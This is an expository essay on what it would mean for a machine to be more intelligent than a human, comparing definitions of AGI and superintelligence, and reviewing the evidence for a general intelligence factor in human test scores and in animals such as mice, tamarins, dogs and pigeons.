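# What it would mean to surpass human intelligence, and whether general intelligence exists outside humans

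## What "more intelligent than a human" could mean

Superintelligence is the common name for a mind much more intelligent than any human. In most discussions that mind is a machine. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, traces the idea to I. J. Good in the 1960s and to Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 that a thinking machine "might think more intelligently than we do". Philosophers, computer scientists and psychologists still disagree about whether such a mind is possible and whether humans could follow its thinking. They disagree partly because people use "more intelligent than a human" in several ways, and a claim that is plainly true in one sense can be doubtful or false in another.

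### Intelligence, AGI and superintelligence

One workable definition of intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) use this definition in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* and cite closely related ones from computer science. A thermostat just about qualifies, since it uses a temperature reading to keep a room warm. The definition does not require consciousness. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) also leaves consciousness out and measures intelligence by behaviour alone because, he argues, a system with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

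General intelligence, on this approach, is the ability to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. It comes in degrees, because even a simple agent can reach some goals in some environments, and no finite agent can reach every goal in all of them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that almost any human plan would fail in the deep sea or the middle of the sky, much as a language model on a server would fail in a desert with no power source. How general a mind is therefore depends on which goals and environments one counts. Humans look very broad when judged by the ones they tend to choose, whereas a chess program is narrow by nearly any selection.

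Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American, for *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, that the term caught on in the late 1990s and early 2000s among researchers who thought their colleagues had settled for systems that did a single task, such as IBM's chess-playing Deep Blue. Definitions still vary. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which excludes tasks that nobody pays for. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind described it as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", which requires only that AI match humans. A 2023 DeepMind proposal graded systems in levels from "Emerging" to "Superhuman" but did not specify which tasks to test,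 or how many.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) is the standard starting point for what lies beyond AGI. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than humans can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later gave the most familiar definition of "superintelligence" in *Superintelligence* (2014), as a mind whose cognitive performance "greatly exceeds" that of humans "in virtually all domains of interest". This covers both a mind that does what a human mind does, only much faster, and one that can do intellectual work humans in practice cannot. The reading guide *Superintelligence 5*, using terms from Bostrom's book,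 calls these speed superintelligence and quality superintelligence.

### Three senses of "surpass"

The least demanding sense is "better at a chosen task". Calculators have surpassed humans at arithmetic for decades, and bats have always been better at interpreting sonar. Good's argument requires only this sense. In Chalmers's reconstruction, the key step is that a machine is better than humans at designing machines. A system that was useless at everything else could still start the sequence, provided that each machine designed one that was better at designing machines than itself.

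People who talk about overall intelligence usually mean something like an average of an agent's scores on many tasks, weighted by how much each task counts. Dominance is a stricter relation that needs no weights. One agent dominates another if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one.

Some invented scores show how a system could be more intelligent than a human in one sense but not in another. Suppose proving theorems, translating, and making coffee in a stranger's kitchen are each marked out of ten. People often attribute the coffee task, a proposed test of AGI, to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

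| | Theorems | Translation | Coffee | Average, equal weights | Average, half the weight on coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Machine A | 9 | 9 | 2 | 6.67 | 5.5 |
| Machine B | 9 | 9 | 7 | 8.33 | 8 |

With equal weights, machine A leads the human by 6.67 to 6. If coffee gets half the weight and the other two tasks get a quarter each, the human leads by 6 to 5.5, though neither agent has changed. If coffee carries a share *w* of the weight and the other two tasks split the rest equally, machine A averages 9 − 7*w* and the human always averages 6. Machine A therefore leads only when *w* is below 3/7, or about 43 per cent. Anyone who calls machine A "smarter overall" is assuming, perhaps unknowingly, that coffee carries less weight than that.

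Neither the human nor machine A dominates the other. Machine B dominates the human, so no choice of weights can put the human ahead of it. But if the human beats a machine on even one task, giving nearly all the weight to that task puts the human ahead. So a machine matches or beats the human under every possible weighting if and only if it dominates the human or ties on every task.

Dominance has a second advantage. It depends only on the order of the scores on each task, so changing a task's units cannot affect who dominates whom. Averages do depend on the units. If the coffee task is marked out of 100 instead of ten, the human gets 60 and machine A gets 20, and the human wins with "equal" weights, averaging 24 to machine A's 12.7 or so.

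Dominance does depend on the list of tasks. Without the coffee column, machine A dominates the human. Something similar happened to the definition of AGI. Machines kept struggling to manipulate physical objects. Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world, narrowing first to cognitive tasks and then to whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

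The published definitions compare intelligence in different ways. Good's is close to dominance over everybody, since his machine must far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Bostrom's is dominance with a large margin ("greatly"), a few exemptions ("virtually all") and a selected list of tasks ("of interest"). The OpenAI and DeepMind definitions of AGI require success at *most* tasks, which is a headcount. On the invented list, machine A passes that test by two tasks to one, even for someone who thinks coffee matters more than the other two combined. Chalmers assumes for simplicity, while warning that this could be questioned, that some measure assigns an intelligence value to any system, which amounts to supposing that somebody has already settled the weights.

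### Which human?

"Human level" is also unclear. It can refer to an average person, to the best expert in each field, or to all of humanity working together, and these levels are far apart. Suppose the sixes in the table are an average adult's scores, and the best living translator would score 9.5 at translation. Machine B then dominates the average adult but scores lower than the translator at translation.

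Writers use different reference points, sometimes within one argument. Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. His "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe an intelligence explosion that ends in systems whose capabilities far surpass "those of biological humanity as a whole". Bostrom uses both an individual and a collective threshold. In a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, a machine first reaches parity with a human baseline, later with the combined intellectual capability of all humanity, and eventually reaches "strong superintelligence", vastly beyond that. The collective threshold is much harder to reach, because humanity has specialists in everything, people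 who check each other's work, and libraries. A machine could outperform any individual person and still be less capable than a large research institute.

Even a carefully worded definition of human-level intelligence can be ambiguous. Bostrom reports surveys that asked experts when to expect machine intelligence able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". A typical human cannot perform surgery, so the literal definition requires almost no surgical skill, but it requires a great deal if respondents pictured a typical surgeon. Bostrom also mentions that some researchers, when interviewers asked for dates, thought the notion of a human level ill-defined or misleading.

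The human standard also changes over time, so a machine that matched an average adult of 1700 at arithmetic would not be impressive today. Schoolchildren now learn to program and pass calculus, which the cognitive neuroscientist Gary Lupyan, speaking to Scientific American, called "completely outside the realm of possibility" for people a few hundred years ago. He does not think that today's children are necessarily more intelligent. They have inherited more knowledge and spend their school years on different things.

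### Kelly's objection

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argued in "The Myth of a Superhuman AI" (2017) that intelligence is not a single dimension, and so "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept". He rejects the picture of a ladder with small animals on the low rungs, humans higher up, and machines about to climb past. If the ladder existed, he writes, one should be able to rank a gorilla, an octopus, a parrot and a squirrel from least to most intelligent, and nobody has evidence of such an order. Zoologists find different bundles of abilities instead. By Kelly's account, a squirrel can remember the exact locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human could do, but is less capable in other ways. He expects machines to have their own bundles of abilities, and to be valuable chiefly because they think differently from people.

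Even if he is right about the dimensions, his conclusion does not follow. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, explains why with an example from baseball. Playing centre field takes several separate skills, including running, throwing and hitting with power, but every major-league centre fielder is vastly better at it than the post's writer because they are better at every one of those skills. Similarly, one entity can be more intelligent than another by being superior in every dimension of intelligence. This relation, called dominance, gives "smarter than humans" a clear meaning without placing all minds on a single scale. Some pairs, like Kelly's parrot and octopus, may still have no order because each may be better at something.

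A reader who commented on the post was not fully satisfied. The reader wrote that people know pretty well what the component skills of centre field are and can measure them objectively, and asked whether they understand intelligence as well. This objection seems to me too simple to refute the reply, but it does limit it.

Dominance is always relative to a list of tasks. The list of tasks that require intelligence has no natural end, so no finite set of tests can establish dominance over all of them, though a single task that a human does better would refute it. People can, however, check a claim of dominance over a stated list, such as the subjects of a university or the work of a law firm.

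Kelly makes a separate prediction, that "no one entity will do all we do better". He is denying that any machine will ever dominate humans, which assumes that the two can be meaningfully compared. His main reason is the engineering rule that nobody can optimise every dimension at once, so an all-purpose device loses to specialised ones. He adds that after 200 years of industry no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does physically. The psychologist Alison Gopnik similarly told Scientific American that cognitive abilities can be in tension with each other. Young children learn fast and flexibly, and for related reasons they are bad at long-term planning.

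Such trade-offs are real, but they apply to agents with the same resources. A machine with far more computation than a brain might lose to specialised machines at every task and still beat humans at all of them. Whether anyone will build such a machine is an empirical question that the engineering rule does not settle. The Princeton post predicts a long period in which machines are better at some aspects of intelligence and humans at others, with machines overtaking humans on more and more of them.

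Being "more intelligent than a human" may also not require dominance. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied to Kelly in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019). He notes that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits. Humans therefore do not dominate chimpanzees, and by Kelly's reasoning "smarter than a chimpanzee" would be meaningless too. Russell calls this "cold comfort to the chimpanzees", since they survive only because humans allow it. Dominance on a given list of tasks is enough to make one mind smarter than another on that list, but the chimpanzee case suggests that a lead on the right few tasks can have much the same practical effect.

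### The open questions and the evidence on them

The choice of weights matters less if intelligence is one measurable quantity. If agents that do well on one task nearly always do well on the others, most reasonable weightings will rank them alike, and cases like machine A will be rare. Psychologists have long found that people's scores on different tests correlate, and they summarise these correlations in a single statistical factor, the g factor. Researchers have looked for the same pattern in animals and in AI systems. But a correlation describes only the population that took the tests, so a pattern found among humans may not hold among machines. Another approach is to define intelligence formally, using a measure that does not start from humans, and prove what follows from it, though the proofs cannot show that the measure was the right one to choose.

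Another question is whether a superior mind would be anything more than a faster mind with a larger memory. Chalmers assumes that speed and intelligence are separate, so that an increase in speed alone does not count as an increase in intelligence. Others have approached the question with thought experiments, which can clarify what people mean by "intelligence" but cannot measure how much a real mind would gain from extra speed. Measuring that requires experiments that give people or programs more time or memory, and the results hold only for the amounts tested.

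Some philosophers argue from the nature of concepts or of language that humans could not understand a mind that surpassed them. The relevant observations come from people who study systems that already outperform humans at something, and these systems mostly surpass humans in the first and least demanding sense.

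## Evidence from human test scores

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little in common. Within a population, scores on different mental tests all correlate positively, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. It is the best reason to think that human intelligence might be one measurable quantity. Psychologists have replicated the finding for more than a century but still disagree about what causes it.

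### Spearman's finding

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman published the results of testing 123 children and adults. He tried not to decide in advance what intelligence was, so he collected several possible measures of it: exam rankings, teachers' opinions of who was bright and, at a village school in Berkshire, the oldest girl's ranking of her schoolmates for "sharpness and common sense out of school". He then compared these with results on simple sensory tests. In the pitch test, a child heard two tones and had to say which was higher, and Spearman looked for the smallest difference at which the child still got about eight answers in ten right.

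His best-known table comes from a preparatory school that mainly trained boys for Harrow.

| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – | 0.40 |
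| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | – |

All fifteen correlations are positive, and they form what Spearman called a hierarchy. They shrink almost steadily towards the right and the bottom of the table, and the ratio between any two columns is roughly the same in every row. In the last four rows, for example, the Classics figure is between 1.02 and 1.16 times the French one. A single shared ability would produce this pattern. If each subject depends on that ability to its own degree, the correlation between two subjects is the product of their two degrees, so the columns have to be proportional.

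Spearman concluded that dissimilar intellectual activities correlate because they all draw on a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". Elsewhere in the paper he went further and claimed that whatever pitch and music had in common was identical to whatever the measures of intelligence had in common. After correcting for measurement error, he calculated the correlation between the two as 1.04 with one formula and 0.96 with another, and averaged them to 1.00. No true correlation can exceed 1, so the 1.04 mostly shows how much chance can affect results from a sample of a few dozen boys.

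### How to extract a factor

An invented example illustrates the calculation behind a general factor. Suppose many people take four tests, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. Rescaling the scores so that each test has a variance (a measure of spread) of 1 gives the four tests a total variance of 4.

The next step is to find the weighted sum of the four scores that spreads people out the most, meaning the one with the largest variance. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise bigger weights would always increase the spread. The four tests are interchangeable here, so the best weights are equal, at one half each. The variance of that sum is a quarter of the total of all sixteen entries in the correlation table. The table has four 1s on the diagonal and twelve 0.5s elsewhere, which add up to 10, so the variance is 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5. This variance is the first eigenvalue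 of the table, and the weighted sum is the first principal component. When all the correlations are equal, the eigenvalue can also be calculated as 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5. The first component therefore accounts for 2.5 of the 4 units of variance, or 62.5 per cent, and the other three account for 12.5 per cent each.

The same procedure applied to Spearman's six subjects gives a first eigenvalue of about 4.1 out of 6, or 68 per cent of the variance. For intelligence tests in general, *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (2021) puts the share at 40 to 60 per cent.

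Such percentages depend partly on the number of tests. With *n* tests that all correlate at *r*, the first component's share of the variance is *r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*. Correlations of 0.5 thus give 62.5 per cent with four tests, 55 per cent with ten and 50.5 per cent with a hundred. Four uncorrelated tests still give 25 per cent, because the variance is split equally among four components. A high share from a small number of tests is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Factor analysis, the method Spearman founded, avoids this problem by splitting each score into a part that the tests share and a part specific to one test. In the invented case, the factor's correlation with each test, called its loading, is √0.5, or about 0.71. Squaring the loading gives the factor's share of each test's variance, which is 50 per cent.

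Even with a general factor of this size, different tests often rank people differently. Suppose two people picked at random take the four tests, and the scores follow a bell curve. The chance that one of them beats the other on all four is 40 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent if the tests were uncorrelated. For *n* tests the chance is 2/(*n* + 1), which falls to 18 per cent for ten tests and 2 per cent for a hundred. So even among humans, a strong general factor means that most reasonable averages put the same person ahead, but that person is rarely better on every test when there are many tests.

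### Two causes, one table

The obvious explanation of the invented table is a single common cause, *g*. Suppose each person's score on each test is 0.71 × *g* plus 0.71 × an ability that only that test measures. Any two tests then share only *g*, so they correlate at 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5.

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson used dice to show that no such cause is necessary. If you repeatedly throw a handful of dice and then rethrow half of them, the totals before and after the rethrow correlate at one half, because half of the dice count in both. In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916), Thomson used dice to represent separate abilities in an imaginary class of 36 boys taking ten tests. Each boy had 145 dice, of which 109 counted towards only one test. The other 36 each counted towards several tests but never more than five, so no die counted towards all ten.

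Thomson and his students threw all 5,220 dice, added up the marks and applied Spearman's check for a general factor. A general factor should give a value of 1, and the dice gave an average of 1.04. Anyone who had not seen the dice would have concluded that the boys differed in general ability. Thomson calculated that researchers would need more than a thousand boys before they could begin to guess whether results like these came from his arrangement or from a true general factor.

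Thomson had designed that arrangement by hand, and Spearman objected to this. In the later version of Thomson's model, the overlaps arise by chance, because the mind contains a great many independent elements, which he called bonds, and each test draws on a random selection of them. *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) gives the expected correlation between two tests as √(*p*₁*p*₂), where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the fractions of the elements that each test draws on. If there are 1,000 elements and each of the four tests draws on 500, any two tests will share about 250. Half of each test's elements are then common to both, and the expected correlation is 0.5.

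This is the same table as before, with the same first eigenvalue of 2.5, so the correlations alone cannot show which mechanism produced them. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary reached the same conclusion about real test data in *Measuring mental capacity* (2013), calling the two models "statistically indistinguishable" although they imply very different things about the brain. Thomson did not claim to have refuted Spearman. He wrote that, as far as the mathematics went, the existence of general ability was "an entirely open question".

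Tredoux thinks the random version assumes *g* in pieces instead of explaining it, because an element that can contribute to any test is already a small piece of general ability. He also complains that Thomson never said how a mind would select the right elements for a problem or combine their work. The second complaint is fair, since Thomson declined to say what a bond was. The first is partly about wording. In the four-test example, only one element in sixteen takes part in all four tests, and one in sixteen takes part in none. Someone with a high *g* in this model has a high total across many unrelated elements, much as a rich person may own many unrelated assets. Thomson's model therefore has no single thing in the brain that corresponds to *g*, as Spearman's does.

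### Rival accounts

Spearman's own data contained more than a general factor. At the preparatory school, marks for two kinds of work in the same language, Latin or French, correlated slightly more strongly than Latin marks did with French marks. He calculated that about 74 per cent of what the Latin marks had in common was also shared with the French marks, leaving 26 per cent specific to each language. Psychologists now call such clusters group factors. Louis Thurstone went further and proposed seven separate factors with no *g* above them, but scores on those factors also correlated with one another. According to *The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model* (2017), Thurstone eventually accepted a *g* at a higher level.

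The most widely used description today, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, keeps both kinds of factor. It combines John Carroll's survey of factor studies with the work of Raymond Cattell and John Horn. The model places *g* at the top and, below it, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), crystallised knowledge (what a person has learned) and processing speed. Holden and Tanenbaum (2023), in *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable*, count eight broad abilities. *The inter-association between face processing, intelligence, and autistic-like nonverbal communication* (2025) counts nine, with more than a hundred narrow abilities at the bottom. The 2025 paper treats the model as open to additions. The hierarchy is useful to people on every side of the argument as a summary of which scores go together. Many psychologists also believe that *g* causes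 everything beneath it, but the correlations do not establish that.

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different cause in 2006, which they call mutualism. Abilities help one another to grow during childhood. A larger vocabulary makes it easier to reason, for example, and better reasoning makes it easier to work out what new words mean. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, explain the model, which borrows its equations from ecology. The growth of ability *x*ᵢ over time is

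d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ/*K*ᵢ

where the sum runs over all the other abilities *x*ⱼ. The first term describes growth at a rate *a*ᵢ that slows as the ability approaches its own limit *K*ᵢ, which depends on genes and environment. The second term is the help it gets from the other abilities, with *M*ᵢⱼ as the strength of each link. Setting the growth to zero shows where the ability ends up: *x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ. An adult's ability is its own limit plus whatever the others have contributed.

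The limits are uncorrelated in this model, so a child with a high limit for vocabulary is no more likely than anyone else to have a high limit for reasoning. The adult abilities still correlate. If four abilities have limits that vary independently and by equal amounts, and every link has a strength of 0.16, the correlations at the end of development are 0.5. The model is therefore a third mechanism that could produce the invented table. The links do not have to be strong. In this example, raising one limit by 10 points would raise that ability by about 11 points and each of the others by fewer than 3. This fits van der Maas and colleagues' observation that training one ability often does little for others.

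Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory, from 2016, is closer to Thomson's. It also attributes the correlations to processes that tests share, but specifies them further. Some are executive processes used in many kinds of task, and others are specific to a domain, such as words or space. Two tests from different domains can then correlate because both use the executive processes, without a general ability causing the correlation. In *Life Beyond “General Intelligence”*, Kovacs and Conway conclude that IQ is an index of specific abilities.

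These accounts disagree mainly about whether *g* causes test scores or only summarises them. Van der Maas and colleagues illustrate the difference by comparing a factor from a set of cheap thermometers with an economic index. The thermometers agree because the same real temperature moves them all. An economic index summarises how companies are doing but does not make them prosper. Spearman's followers treat *g* like the temperature, while in mutualism, process overlap and Thomson's model it is more like the index.

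Each account faces objections. After a century of research, scientists still don't agree on what *g* is in the brain. Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, both defenders of *g*, argued against Thomson that some very narrow tests load heavily on *g*, and that brain damage can destroy one ability and spare the rest. They also argued that scores for repeating digits forwards and backwards often correlate only modestly, though the two tasks should share many elements. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that these findings are robust. Gilles Gignac argued against mutualism that *g* is stable from about age three, when abilities have had little time to strengthen one another. Van der Maas and Kees-Jan Kan replied that Gignac's main premise was wrong. Van der Maas and colleagues now think several of these mechanisms probably operate together, and they have built a model that includes sampling, mutualism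 and a few especially central processes such as working memory.

### The case for *g*

The statistical case for *g* is strong. The positive manifold has appeared in many populations and with many sets of tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites work in which separately constructed sets of tests, meant to measure different abilities, yielded *g* factors that correlated with one another above 0.95. If *g* were just a product of the tests chosen, different sets should have yielded different factors.

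General factors also predict outcomes outside testing, and *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* lists academic achievement, job performance, income, health and length of life. About half of the variance in test intelligence is stable between the ages of 11 and about 80, according to an article in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society.

This evidence rules out the idea that *g* is a quirk of one test, but it does not settle the cause. Thomson's model also predicts the agreement between different sets of tests. If two sets contain *k* tests each, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the two total scores correlate at *k*/(*k* + 1). With twenty tests in each set, that is about 0.95, whichever mechanism produced the correlations between individual tests. Adding up enough tests averages out what is specific to each, so both totals approach the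 same quantity, even if that quantity is itself a sum of many things. A score can also predict outcomes without reflecting a single cause. A country's average income predicts its life expectancy, though the average only summarizes what people earn.

Krakauer's distinction between two meanings of *g* helps explain why published statements about its status seem to conflict. Psychometric *g* is the statistical regularity, and psychological *g* is a single capacity that causes it. *The shared variance amongst the measures of individual differences and trait EI* (2026) describes the existence of *g* as "presently largely undisputed", which is true of the regularity. Thomson, van der Maas and Kovacs all accept the regularity and dispute only the capacity.

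Genetic research has not settled the matter either. *Distinguishing specific from broad genetic associations between external correlates and common factors* (2025) extracted a factor from the genetic variance shared by seven cognitive measures and found that it was associated with 15 of 20 other traits. It also found signs of more specific genetic routes to five of the 20, including educational attainment. So even when a general factor predicts an outcome, it may not explain the whole connection. Genes that affect many abilities could do so through one capacity or through many overlapping elements.

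Following people over time is more promising, because the mechanisms predict different patterns of change. If mutualism is right, a gain in one ability should lead to later gains in others. In 2026, Ren and colleagues reported this pattern among 160 primary-school children in China, whom they tested three times on associative learning and fluid intelligence. A comment in August, *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, reanalysed the study with simulated data and judged the evidence inconclusive.

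### What differences between people leave out

A correlation measures whether the people above average on one test are also above average on another. The calculation begins by subtracting the average, so it discards whatever everyone has in common. If everyone scored 50 points higher on every test, no correlation or factor would change.

Nearly all humans can learn a language, plan for next week and learn from what others tell them. These abilities may account for most of the cognitive difference between humans and chimpanzees, but they contribute to *g* only to the extent that people differ in them. Van der Maas and colleagues give the example of arithmetic, where psychologists could know how people do sums without knowing why some do them better than others, or the reverse.

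Test design further limits what human scores can show. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, point out that test designers remove questions that everyone or no one can answer, because neither kind distinguishes between people. The remaining questions cover only the range of difficulty in which people differ. *Binet's Error* (2017) criticizes the effect on psychology. It argues that a theory of intelligence should first explain what makes one problem harder than another, but that most of the field turned away from that question to study how many abilities there are and how they are related.

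Average test scores can rise while the correlations between tests weaken. *Inconsistent Flynn effect patterns may be due to a decreasing positive manifold* (2024) compared test results from 2005 to 2024. Scores rose in every domain, by between 0.18 and 1.24 standard deviations (a common measure of how spread out scores are). Over the same years, the share of variance that a single factor explained fell by about four to seven percentage points. Abilities had become somewhat less general in the statistical sense, and a person who tracked only *g* could have mistaken this for a decline in ability.

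Differences between people are also a poor guide to how any one of them develops. *Beyond Structure and Change* (Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues, 2026) combines four studies of Greek-speaking children. In the study that tested children in three successive years, the correlations between tests barely changed, but the children who improved broadly in the first year were not the ones who did so in the second. In another, children between five and seven had 30 sessions of attention training, and their abilities moved together over time much less closely than the differences between children would suggest. Across the four studies, the researchers found that *g* was stable but had very little to do with how individual children changed. They still believe that a common mechanism underlies *g*, but their theory predicts that differences between children will be a weaker guide to individual development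 in some phases of childhood than in others.

### The IQ scale

An IQ score is based on a person's rank within a sample of people, called the norm group. Alfred Binet set the levels of his 1908 test by the performance of about 200 children, and later test designers also compared each person with a sample. Modern tests convert the person's rank into a point on a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A score of 115 means that the person did better than about 84 per cent of the norm group, and 130 means better than about 98 per cent.

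"Twice as intelligent" therefore has no defined meaning on this scale. Someone with an IQ of 140 does not have twice the intelligence of someone with an IQ of 70, any more than 20°C is twice as hot as 10°C. The average of 100 and standard deviation of 15 are conventions. If test publishers had chosen an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same two people would score 767 and 300, a ratio of about 2.6. Ratios are meaningful only on a scale with a true zero, and no IQ score represents the complete absence of intelligence.

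The idea of an "IQ of 1,000" fails for a related reason. That score is 60 standard deviations above the average, and on a bell curve the odds of a person scoring that high are one in a number with about 785 digits. The top scorer among eight billion people would have an IQ of about 195, and no one can rank higher than first. Real tests have a much lower limit. With a norm group of 2,000 people, first place corresponds to an IQ of about 149, and any higher score is extrapolated.

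A machine can take an IQ test, and psychologists can look up where a human with the same score would rank. Two machines that answer every question correctly get the same IQ, even if one could solve far harder problems than the other. A high human score also helps predict how the person will do at other tasks, because human abilities correlate. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn that ability estimates from different populations are not properly comparable, even on the same test. So a machine's score does not support the same prediction unless abilities correlate in the same way among machines.

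## Evidence from animals

If mice and monkeys also show a positive manifold, it becomes harder to explain the human one by schooling or the habits of test designers. Researchers have looked for a general factor in animals by comparing individuals of one species, as Spearman did with schoolboys, or by comparing whole species. They often write *g* for a factor within a species and *G* for a factor between species, and one can exist without the other.

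### Factors within a species

Mice have supplied most of the data. Louis Matzel and colleagues gave them five tasks, each testing a different kind of learning, and scores on all five correlated positively. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) report in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* that the first factor explained 38 to 43 per cent of the variance in several experiments. With five tasks, that corresponds to an average correlation between tasks of roughly 0.2 to 0.3. Mice that learned well also tended to do well on working memory tests, as people do. But Amici, Barney and colleagues (2012) object in *A Modular Mind?* that the mouse tasks are basically all spatial. If so, the factor might reflect little more than spatial ability.

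Monkeys are harder to test in large numbers. In *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009) gave eleven tasks to 22 cotton-top tamarins, a small New World monkey. One task required reaching around a transparent barrier for a quarter of a Froot Loop, and another required grabbing a raisin as it swung past. Every task loaded positively on a single factor, but the loadings ranged only from 0.25 to 0.54. The average squared loading shows that the factor explains about 13 per cent of the variance, and the loadings imply that two tasks typically correlate at about 0.12. The swinging-raisin task had the lowest loading, which fits the idea that the factor has something to do with thinking.

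The researchers also ranked the monkeys by estimated general ability and checked how often the higher-ranked of two monkeys did better on a task. This happened 64.5 per cent of the time. Because the ranking was based on the same task scores, even random scores would give a figure above 50 per cent, so the researchers ran 10,000 simulations with random scores. Only 2.4 per cent of the simulations gave a higher figure than the real data. Tamarins therefore probably have a small general factor.

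The evidence from chimpanzees is more mixed. Herrmann and colleagues tested chimpanzees and human children in 15 areas of physical and social cognition. According to Amici and colleagues' summary, a single factor was not enough to account for the chimpanzees' results. One factor covered the spatial areas, a second covered two physical and two social areas, and no factor covered the rest.

Dog researchers used to report several separate factors too. Bognár, Turcsán and colleagues (2024), in *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition*, think this was partly because most earlier studies extracted factors in a way that forces them to be uncorrelated, which can hide a common factor above them. They tested 129 dogs, aged 2 to 14, on seven cognitive tasks, such as following a pointing hand and finding the opening of a box after it had moved to another side, and found a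 common factor above the narrower ones. Old dogs decline at many things together, so part of the common factor could be the difference between young and old dogs.

Age also mattered among the 22 pigeons that Flaim and Blaisdell tested, which were between 1 and 18 years old. The birds learned which picture of a food went with which picture of an animal, remembered an image over a short delay, adjusted when the rewarded choice changed, and pecked at a target as fast as they could. When Flaim and Blaisdell analyzed all four tasks, they found two components, neither with uniformly positive loadings. When they left out the reaction-time task, every loading on the first component was positive. They had reason to try both analyses, since they could not separate a pigeon's decision time from its movement time. The positive result is still weak evidence, because three unrelated tests will all have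 loadings of the same sign on their first component a quarter of the time by chance.

### What an average correlation of 0.185 means

In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) examined the correlations from which factors are derived. They collected 555 correlations from animal studies and found an average of 0.185, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.087 to 0.287. They concluded that support for general intelligence in animals was relatively weak.

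If scores follow a bell curve and the correlation between two tasks is 0.185, an animal that beats another on one task will also beat it on the second 56 per cent of the time. Chance would give 50 per cent, and the correlation of 0.5 in the invented human example would give 67 per cent.

The first component looks much more impressive than this. With six tests that all correlate at 0.185, it accounts for (1 + 5 × 0.185) / 6 = 0.32, or 32 per cent of the variance, compared with 17 per cent for six unrelated tests. The share would be 24 per cent at the lower end of the interval and 41 per cent at the upper end. Some researchers take a share above 30 per cent as the mark of a *g* factor, and *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* describes *g* in those terms. Six tests with the average animal correlation would pass that threshold, but so would three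 unrelated tests, since each would account for 33 per cent of the variance.

*A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems* cites three earlier searches for a general factor, each using six tasks. In these searches, 6, 8 and 12 of the fifteen correlations between pairs of tasks were below 0.25, but single-factor explanations persisted.

The choice of tasks can also produce a factor, even if researchers don't intend it. van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2018), in *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, raised pheasants under identical conditions and gave 31 of them nine tasks. All nine together produced no significant factor. The team then tested all 84 possible sets of six tasks. Fourteen sets produced a significant factor, so a study that used only one of those sets could have reported a *g* factor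 for pheasants. In those fourteen sets, the factor explained 28 to 35 per cent of the variance.

Even so, the interval for the correlations excludes zero, and when Poirier and colleagues analysed species separately, they found significantly positive correlations in all four mammal species and five of the seven bird species.

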